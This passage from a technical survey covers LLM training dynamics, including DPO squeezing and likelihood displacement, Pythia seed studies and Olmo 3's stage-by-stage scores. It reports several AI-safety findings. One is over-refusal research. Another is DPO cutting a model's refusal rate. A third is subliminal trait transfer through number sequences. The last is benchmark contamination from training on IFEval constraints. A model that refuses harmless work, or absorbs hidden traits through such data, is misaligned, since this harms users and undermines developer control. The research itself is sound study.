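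For longer answers, the formula applies at each position, with the prompt and earlier tokens as context, and sums the contributions from every token of the training answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of a reply, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

Switching from SFT to DPO changes $\mathcal{G}$. DPO has one such term for the preferred answer and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one:

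$$\mathcal{G}^{\pm}=\beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\chi^{\pm})-e_{y^{\pm}}\big)$$

The symbol $\chi^{\pm}$ is the prompt together with the preferred or rejected answer. $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which starts at 0.5 and rises as the model learns to separate the pair. Each $\mathcal{G}$ is multiplied by its own $\mathcal{K}$ because the two answers are different text. The definitions of $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{K}$ stay the same, but their values depend on the model's current weights, so an earlier stage can alter the effect of a later one even when the data and the loss are identical.

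The formula describes one small step, but real training takes thousands, during which all three terms change. To reason about whole runs, Ren and Sutherland assume that an example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable. They checked this on a digit classifier and on language models, but it doesn't hold everywhere. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracked influence in a model that was learning a hierarchy of categories. While the model was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it began to tell mammals from birds, the same extra weight made "sparrow" harder to learn. Influence may be steadier in fine-tuning, which starts with features that pretraining has already formed. The assumption looks least safe when a stage teaches the model something new.

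### Why SFT can spread answers to the wrong questions

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and, every 25 updates, recorded the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts.

The demonstrated answers became more likely throughout training. The probability of rephrased versions rose slightly at first and then fell. Training raises it because they resemble the demonstration, which makes $\mathcal{K}$ large, but all probabilities must sum to 1, so making the demonstration more likely also pushes the probabilities of other answers down. As the model fits its examples, $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks, and the upward effect becomes weaker than the downward one. Randomly shuffled words, for which $\mathcal{K}$ should be close to zero, became less likely from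 the start.

The probability of answers to other questions in the training set kept rising, although those answers were wrong for the prompt. Suppose one example asks for the capital of Australia and another for the capital of New Zealand. When the model trains on the Australian answer, the context for each later token is the question plus the answer so far. Most of that context stays the same when the Australian answer follows the New Zealand question instead. A training step that makes the next token more likely after the Australian question therefore also makes it more likely after the New Zealand one, and this happens again each time the model trains on the Australian example.

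Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. They measured probabilities and did not test whether generated text contained false statements. Even the demonstrated answers had an average log-probability of about −90 at the end of training, so a model will rarely reproduce a particular long answer in full. If the mechanism matters in practice, it is probably because the model borrows fragments of other answers.

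### The squeezing effect

Unlike SFT, DPO pushes some answers down directly, and this can have an odd result.

The simplest case has one prompt, one token to predict and a separate weight for each logit, so that $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix. Pushing down a token $y^-$ means reversing the sign of $\mathcal{G}$, which gives

$$z_{\text{new}}=z+\eta\,\pi-\eta\,e_{y^-}$$

A step of size $\eta$ raises each token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's probability, and also lowers the penalised token's logit by $\eta$. In an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one step of size 1 pushes down the last.

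| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Before × exp(change) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 1.410 | 0.803 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.244 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Fourth (penalised) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.756, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new probabilities. The first token gains 0.103. Of this, 0.008 comes from the penalised token, which started at only 0.01. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, which were not penalised. Their logits rose, but by too little to offset the larger total. In this example, a token gains probability only if its starting probability is above $\ln 1.756\approx0.563$, and only the first token meets that condition.

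If the same step instead pushes down the most likely token, the four probabilities become 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012, so all the other tokens become more likely. The squeezing effect is therefore worst when the penalised token was already unlikely. This is common in the usual form of DPO, which trains on fixed text that the model might never have produced. If the model generates both answers itself, the rejected one tends to start out more likely, and Ren and Sutherland think this helps explain why DPO works better on a model's own samples.

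In their DPO runs, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at every position in each preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). During SFT, the log-probability of the demonstrated answers had risen only from −130 to −90. Concentrating this much probability on the top choices may cause a model to repeat phrases, a known fault of models after preference optimisation.

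The longer a model had trained on demonstrations during SFT, the more probability the preferred answers lost under DPO. Ren and Sutherland also tried running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely when DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, the altered model won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one after SFT, and 69 per cent after both had gone through four epochs of identical DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. A developer who compared the two models only after SFT would therefore have chosen the one that did worse after DPO.

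*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the same effect in terms of curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Downward pushes make errors grow fastest along directions of highest curvature. As a remedy, the paper proposes an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

### When preferred answers lose probability

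The squeezing calculation can't explain every fall in a preferred answer's probability. If the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the two $\pi$ terms in DPO's gradient cancel, leaving an update that pushes the preferred token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down. If each logit had its own weight, the preferred token's probability would have to rise.

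In real models, the preferred answer often loses probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. Both can fall together because the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt that asked for a one-token reply. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and versions of "Yes" gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call a shift to an answer with the opposite meaning catastrophic and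 a shift to one with the same meaning benign.

Their explanation concerns $\mathcal{K}$, which is not the identity matrix in a real model. The network turns the context into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token has a vector of its own, its unembedding $W_j$, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, so the logit of any token $j$ changes in proportion to

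$$W_j\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})$$

"No" and "Never" both have a negative meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share. In an invented two-dimensional example, "No" is $(-1,\,0.5)$, "Never" is $(-1,\,-0.5)$ and "Yes" is $(1,\,1)$, where the first number stands for meaning and the second for plainness of style. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0,\,1)$, so only style remains. A step of size 1 in this direction that moves only the hidden embedding changes the logits by 0.5 for "No", −0.5 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.82, 0.02 and 0.16. After five such steps, "Yes" has a probability of about 0.59 and "No" about 0.41, although the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened at every step, as the loss requires.

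For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings along each answer to get $H^+$ and $H^-$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

and a higher value predicts more displacement. Because the embeddings come from the model, the same preference pair can be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

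They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. These results are good practical support for the theory, although it makes the drastic simplification of treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter. In a real network, the embeddings for different contexts all come from the same weights and change together.

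*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of failed answers, and finds a related displacement. Its proposed remedy is to identify tokens in a failed answer that training should not penalise.

### RL's Razor: learning from one's own samples

The squeezing effect suggests that lowering a sample's probability does less harm when the model generated that sample itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make a broader argument for training on such samples. Many different policies can solve a new task, and they argue that reinforcement learning tends to preserve old skills by finding a policy close to the starting model, while SFT may end up far from it, depending on the demonstrations.

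Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ gives a probability of 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another and 0.6 to wrong answers. Discarding the wrong samples raises the correct answers to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this new distribution from $\pi_0$ is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$, the lowest possible for a distribution with only correct answers. If SFT demonstrates only the second answer, the model also becomes perfectly accurate, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training with 0-or-1 rewards converges to the closest fully correct policy available. The proof requires a finite set of answers and a convex family of policies, in which any blend of two policies is also available, but neural networks don't meet the second condition.

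In the main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had no explicit KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but dropped with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

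To isolate the cause, they compared four training objectives on the chemistry task.

| Objective | Source of answers | Pushes wrong answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own samples | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own samples | No | Low |
| SFT | Fixed text | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Fixed text | Yes | High |

Forgetting followed the source of the text, which counts against the rival idea that learning from wrong answers protects old skills.

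Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ over prompts from the new task, which a developer can measure without any data from the old tasks. They did most of this search on a toy problem because the language model runs took too much computation. A small network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and when shown an even digit it could answer with any even digit. They then measured how much it had forgotten about images of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with between 34 and 58 per cent for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

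This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since longer training could increase both divergence and forgetting. In a more convincing test on the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and ran SFT on those. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the choice of demonstrations can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

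The theorem concerns minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which generally has a different value because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In simple cases like the one above, both favour keeping the starting model's proportions among correct answers, so the mismatch may not matter much. A larger omission, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theory doesn't explain why a shift on the new task should damage old skills at all. They also didn't test the largest models.

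### Hard examples and the pretraining data

These theories all take the starting model as given and leave out pretraining. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, model all the stages together, which requires a far simpler learner.

The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with only one layer and no softmax. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i,\,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and the model must estimate the hidden weight vector $w$. The inputs $x_i$ come from a bell-shaped distribution. Its covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction, is $\Sigma_0$ in pretraining and $\Sigma_0+\Delta$ in the final test, where $\Delta$ represents the new skill. In post-training, the model reaches its estimate over $k$ steps. SFT supplies the correct intermediate estimate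 at every step, while the stand-in for reinforcement learning penalises only the error in the final estimate.

With long prompts, each step multiplies the error in a given direction by roughly $-\Delta/\Sigma_0$. If a direction had a variance of 1 in pretraining and its variance is 0.5 higher in the test, the error halves at each step. If the variance was 0.1 in pretraining and is 1 higher in the test, the error grows tenfold at each step and is 1,000 times its original size after three.

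In this sense, an example is hard for the pretrained model if it lies in a direction that pretraining barely covered. SFT works best on such examples, because the model already handles the other directions. In simulations with 400 dimensions, when the SFT data also overlapped slightly with what pretraining had covered, adding more of it helped at first and then did harm. When training uses only the final estimate, the loss in a poorly covered direction becomes so steep that only tiny learning rates are stable, so this method needs much more data and suits skills that the model has partly learned. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that pretraining data should be balanced across skills, including ones that only post-training will bring out.

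The same pattern appeared in a GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million weights, but on the same regression task. The theory also assumes unlimited pretraining data and keeps one of the layer's two weight matrices fixed during post-training. The features are fixed too, so the model can't develop a new way to represent its inputs. "Hard" here means unfamiliar, whereas a maths problem can be hard because it needs many familiar steps.

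Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of reinforcement learning is their biggest departure from practice. Their version has no sampling or rewards and gives the model the correct final answer, so it produces enormous gradients on an unfamiliar task. GRPO gets no signal from such a task when every answer in a group is wrong. Both are reasons to use reinforcement learning on problems the model can already sometimes solve, but they are different reasons, so evidence that this works doesn't confirm the theory.

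## Pretraining checkpoints: what Pythia and its repeat runs show

Most developers release only the final weights of a pretraining run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of models designed for studying the whole run. No other public suite at the time combined a wide range of model sizes, open training data, a known data order and frequent checkpoints.

Pythia originally had eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Models with 14 million and 31 million weights were added later. Each training step processes about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English-language corpus. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Researchers can look up exactly which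 text a model processed between any two checkpoints. A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The models are small by current standards and were trained on less text than newer models such as Olmo 3 7B, which used about 20 times as many tokens. None of the Pythia models has been through SFT or preference optimisation.

In one case study, Biderman and colleagues found that only after step 65,000, and only in models with 2.8 billion or more weights, did accuracy on a task begin to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the corpus. In another, they retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of the run with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which lowered gender bias on a targeted benchmark. The pronoun study is an experiment because it compares branches that differ in one respect. The term-frequency finding comes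 from observing a single run at each size, so step 65,000 could be typical of large models or an accident of those runs.

### Nine more seeds for each small model

To measure such accidents, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added training runs with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. This produced about 7,000 new checkpoints and brought the total to 50 runs, including the originals. A new seed changes the initial weights and the data order. It also changes the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. All the new models are much smaller than 2.8 billion parameters, so these runs can't settle the question about step 65,000.

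Most results were stable, and runs of the same size usually ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' internal representations. At every size, the probes improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The researchers report that most of the gains in test performance came between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although accuracy dropped at some point in that range at every size except 410M.

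Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new seed with the original run using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models shared wrong default answers, and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25 per cent, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5 per cent of the questions.

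Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model were clear outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs whose training loss had sudden spikes. Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states. With five states, the stable runs moved through them in order. The outliers entered one state too soon, skipped the usual next one and later returned to an earlier state. These irregularities began long before their test scores worsened.

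The method is less useful for stopping bad runs early, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. States fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also identified the two bad 410M runs, but a good fit is easy to get with only ten runs when two are extreme. A researcher who trained the 410M model only once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an unstable run, and no other run to compare it with.

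### From word frequency to context

Test answers are a coarse way to compare models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) instead compared full probability distributions over the next token. At each of the five sizes, they calculated the KL divergence between models trained from five different seeds, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The models did not simply grow more alike during training.

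| Training steps | Tokens processed by the end | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 34 million | All tokens about equally likely | Barely changes |
| 16–256 | 0.5 billion | Overall word frequencies | Falls sharply |
| 256–2,000 | 4.2 billion | Words that depend on context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000–128,000 | 268 billion | The same, with more use of distant context | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models |

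Loss fell throughout, so the seeds' predictions moved closer to the data even while they moved apart from each other. This can happen if the seeds learn different things first. Suppose a certain word follows context A 90 per cent of the time and context B 10 per cent of the time, and both contexts are equally common. Two models that have learned only the word's overall frequency give it 50 per cent in both contexts, with an average loss of 0.693. If one model then learns the right figure for A and the other learns the right figure for B, each model's average loss falls to 0.509, but their predictions now differ in both contexts.

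For the smallest models, the seeds ended training about as far apart as they began. Across sizes, predictions converged well for function words such as "the" and "of" and less for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the seeds finished further apart than they started. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the early changes happen while the learning rate is still rising, which may affect where the boundaries fall. *PolyPythias* found that average scores are stable across seeds, but these results show that predictions for particular words can still vary a great deal.

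The shift from word frequency to context also occurs in models other than Pythia. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 model instances, each a checkpoint from a particular run, including Pythia, its extra seeds and a set of GPT-2 models. They also trained 18 models, with six seeds for each of three architectures: a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens directly, whereas Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of them. All three architectures processed the same text at the same steps.

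At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log-probability that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that were not in its training data. They then fitted a linear regression:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w\mid c)\approx b_0+b_1\log p_1(w)+b_5\log p_5(w\mid c)+b_s\,s(w,c)$$

Here $w$ is the word and $c$ is the text before it. $p_1$ is the word's frequency in the corpus, and $p_5$ is its 5-gram probability, an estimate from corpus counts of how often it follows the previous four words. For "day" after "the end of the", $p_1$ reflects how common "day" is anywhere in the corpus, and $p_5$ reflects how often it completes that phrase. $s$ measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the context. All the variables are on a common scale, so the coefficients show how strongly the model's predictions follow each one when the others are held fixed.

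The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. In the first phase, $b_1$ rose from about zero to its peak and $b_s$ rose with it, while $b_5$ stayed flat or dipped slightly. In the second, $b_1$ fell as $b_5$ climbed. In the third, the coefficients began to level off. In simple correlations, the models' predictions matched single-word frequencies best at first, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. Larger models moved further away from plain word frequency. They also changed phase sooner in Pythia but later in the GPT-2 set, so size alone doesn't determine the timing.

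At the peak of $b_1$, the regression accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then dropped, but after the first steps of training it stayed at about half or more. These figures describe a model's predictions and don't prove that it stores tables of word counts. They are highest when the model is least capable. Michaelov and colleagues note that in the last phase, when the three measures explain less of the models' behaviour, the larger Pythia models begin to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The unexplained behaviour probably includes much of what developers later want to fine-tune.

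The evidence across architectures covers only early training. The Mamba and RWKV models had 130 and 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the tokens in a Pythia run.

### Changing the order of the data

Pythia's repeat runs shuffle the corpus at random. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) asked whether a deliberate order would change the phases. They cut the Pile into fixed samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models from 14M to 410M on all of them, either in random order or in one of three curricula. The curricula sorted samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Training a single 410M model took about 2,730 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so at 1B they used only the random and verb-variety orders.

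They then fitted one hidden Markov model with five states to runs from all four orderings. The runs passed through the same sequence of states but spent different lengths of time in each. Runs with the frequency curriculum stayed longer in one state, and runs with the other two curricula stayed longer in a later one. This joint analysis used only the 14M model, so it is weak evidence that data order has equally little effect on the phases of larger models.

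The order did affect how stable training was. Randomly ordered runs tended to have noisier gradients in models up to 70M parameters. In models up to 160M, those runs also ended with a sharp change in the layer that turns internal representations into token scores, as the layer became concentrated on a few directions. Elgaar and Amiri link this to small models reaching the limit of their capacity. The differences were mostly gone by 410M and small at 1B.

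The curricula affected particular abilities unevenly. The verb-variety curriculum improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410M model. The frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, much of its accuracy advantage disappeared, so the benefit depended partly on the direction of sorting.

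They acknowledge the main confound, which is that sorting by a linguistic score also sorts by source. Under the frequency curriculum, code and technical forums came early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late. Any effect could therefore come from the text's difficulty, its subject or both. Sorting samples within each source, while keeping the mix of sources constant, would help separate the two effects.

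### Which data move the weights, and when

Even in random order, the same kind of text may matter more at one point in training than at another. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define the influence of an update as the amount by which it brings the weights closer to their final values:

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

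Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $\Delta_t$ the update and $\theta^*$ the final weights. Suppose a model has two weights and must move by $(3,\,4)$ to reach its final weights, a squared distance of 25. An update of $(1,\,1)$ leaves $(2,\,3)$, a squared distance of 13, so its influence is 12. An update of $(1,\,-1)$ leaves $(2,\,5)$, a squared distance of 29, so its influence is −4. Nishida and colleagues split each update's influence among the examples in its batch and estimated it from saved checkpoints for 18 Pythia runs.

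In the first half of training, text about science and computing made up much of the least influential 5 per cent of examples. Later its share of the most influential examples grew, while books and literature became more common among the least influential. Text that the finished 12B model predicted poorly was most influential in the middle of the run, which doesn't fit a simple progression from easy to hard text. Near the end, between 8 and 10 per cent of examples pushed the 1.4B model away from its final weights, compared with at most about 1 per cent for most of the first 70,000 steps.

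The shift from literature to science appeared across sizes and most seeds, but it depends on the definition of influence. When Nishida and colleagues scored examples by how much they would help prediction on a chosen subject, the pattern did not appear consistently. Using a much earlier checkpoint in place of the final weights also changed the rankings considerably. The estimates are least accurate early in training. In a check on the 70M model, their correlation with exact values was about 0.6 early in the run and 0.95 late in the run. These results do not establish what would happen if a developer moved science text to a later stage.

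One of Nishida and colleagues' robustness checks used 160M runs from the PolyPythias release that were meant to vary only the initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that these released runs did not use different initial weights. Their highly consistent influence patterns, which led Nishida and colleagues to suggest that data order may matter more than initialisation, are therefore no evidence about initialisation. The main PolyPythias seeds, which vary initial weights and data order together, remain usable.

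### Fine-tuning the checkpoints themselves

Tang and colleagues had to retrain the faulty models for a study of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's output even though the output never mentions it. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of these sequences and measured how much more likely it was to name that animal than a student trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

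When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint of a 160M model, the preference transferred only weakly until late in pretraining, when transfer rose sharply. The timing of this rise varied between runs. Teachers from early checkpoints had learned the preference almost perfectly, so a lack of preference in the teacher doesn't readily explain the weak transfer. Pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints helped separate their roles. In the original Pythia-160M run, students built on the step 85,000 checkpoint acquired little from any teacher, but numbers from teachers built on that checkpoint had a larger effect on students from later checkpoints. The response to fine-tuning was therefore still changing long after results on the linguistic probes had levelled off, around step 10,000.

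The timing changed when the student was fine-tuned by distillation on its own text, the method Xiaomi uses to merge specialist models. The preference then transferred by step 4,000, with no sharp rise later. The teachers in this version also learned their preference from different data, so the training method may not be the only reason for the difference in timing. Both versions tested a narrow trait in a very small model, and the strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

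Checkpoints can show when an ability appears during pretraining, and repeat runs with different seeds can show how much that timing and the final score vary by chance. Measuring how fine-tuning changes the ability requires fine-tuning the checkpoints, and the result may hold only for the method used.

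## Released pipelines observed stage by stage

Pythia's checkpoints end with pretraining, while Olmo 3's continue through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore test Olmo 3 after each stage and search that stage's data for the source of a change. They can also rerun a stage with part of it altered to test whether that part caused the change.

### Olmo 3 Think, from SFT to reinforcement learning

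Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 7B Think model, each an average of three evaluation runs.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus (coding) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
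| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (the same, harder) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO raised scores most on LiveCodeBench and chat, but lowered them by about 2 points each on MATH and both tests of instruction following. Reinforcement learning then raised instruction following by 12 to 13 points and logic by 6, but reversed some of DPO's gains in science, factual recall and one coding test.

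Instruction following jumped because about 29 per cent of the reinforcement learning prompts train this skill. Some of those prompts use constraints from IFEval, so part of the gain comes from training on the test task.

Ettinger and colleagues measured the noise in their tests by evaluating 14 models three times each. The standard deviation was 0.25 points for MATH and 1.48 for GPQA, so the MATH drop after DPO is hard to dismiss as sampling noise, while the GPQA changes are only about two standard deviations. These figures don't include the variation that would come from training the model again. The team also used its evaluation suite to choose among candidate SFT and DPO checkpoints, so some of each stage's apparent gain may come from picking checkpoints that scored well by chance.

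The table omits the base model, which needs different tests. On those tests, the average maths score rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after mid-training, then fell to 54.4 after long-context extension. The model already had much of its mathematical ability before SFT began.

How long a stage runs also matters. The team first trained the 32B model with 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then later continued to 2,300. The extra steps raised its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 and its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. But its chat score, which had risen from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, fell to 74.2 after 750 steps and back to 69.1 after 2,300.

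### Two branches inside the Olmo 3 report

A sequence of checkpoints gives the effect of reinforcement learning only after DPO. To see what it does without DPO, Ettinger and colleagues also ran 1,000 steps from the 7B SFT checkpoint. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the scores were:

| | Before RL | After RL | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 | +1.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | +1.4 |

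The interaction is −0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero with one evaluation run for each model. It varies more across individual tests. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning added 4.8 points without DPO and 1.5 with it, apparently because DPO had already produced part of the same improvement. The two branches used slightly different problems, since the team removed those that each starting model could easily solve. This probably matters little, because the SFT model did about as well with the problems filtered for the DPO model.

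A second comparison separates the effect of DPO's preferred answers from the effect of contrasting them with rejected ones. Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO, which paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, so it could gain nothing more by imitating them.

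### What happened to Olmo's values

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the chat variant, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A "value" here is a general consideration, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, that influences answers to subjective questions.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a longer forum post about the same model and approach, describes the measurement. The test has 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. A judge model rates how far Olmo's answer favours each value, and the value with the higher rating wins. A Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use for pairs of answers, turns these wins into a score for every value.

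The chat variant's scores changed considerably during SFT and DPO but hardly at all during reinforcement learning. The post attributes this to that last stage using only verifiable rewards. This looks doubtful, because Ettinger and colleagues list general chat as 29 per cent of the Instruct model's reinforcement learning prompts, and for the Think model another language model graded responses to such prompts.

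In the Think model, the safety score rose slightly during DPO. The two variants used different preference data, and a safety benchmark isn't a ranking of values, so the results don't contradict each other. They are, however, evidence against the idea that the DPO algorithm causes a loss of safety by itself.

*RoleConflictBench* (2025) tests models, including the previous-generation OLMo 2, on dilemmas between social roles. In dilemmas about family, OLMo 2 put benevolence first in 37 per cent of its choices as a base model, 64 per cent after SFT and 83 per cent as the finished Instruct model. The last increase reflects all training after SFT, so these figures can't show how much of the 19-point rise came from DPO.

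### Predicting the change before training

Sun and colleagues could predict much of the change in values during DPO from the preference data and the SFT model, without running DPO. Their method uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The forum post describes the calculation as follows.

1. Run the SFT model on a prompt $x$ with its preferred answer $y_w$ and average the activations over the answer's tokens. Do the same with the rejected answer $y_l$. The difference, $v_d=\bar a(x,y_w)-\bar a(x,y_l)$, approximates the direction in which this pair pushes the model.
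2. For each value $k$, use the test's example answers to find a direction $u_k$ in the same space.
3. Take the dot product of the two and average over all $N$ pairs: $s_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_d v_d\cdot u_k$.
4. Rank the values by $s_k$, then train the model and compare this ranking with the actual changes.

Suppose there are two pairs, with differences $(-2,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1)$. Their average is $(-0.5,\,1)$. If caution lies along $(1,\,0)$ and playfulness along $(0,\,1)$, caution scores −0.5 and playfulness scores 1, so the method predicts that playfulness will rise relative to caution. Only the order of the scores is meaningful. A positive score doesn't guarantee a rise, because the value directions may share a component that almost any dataset would push along.

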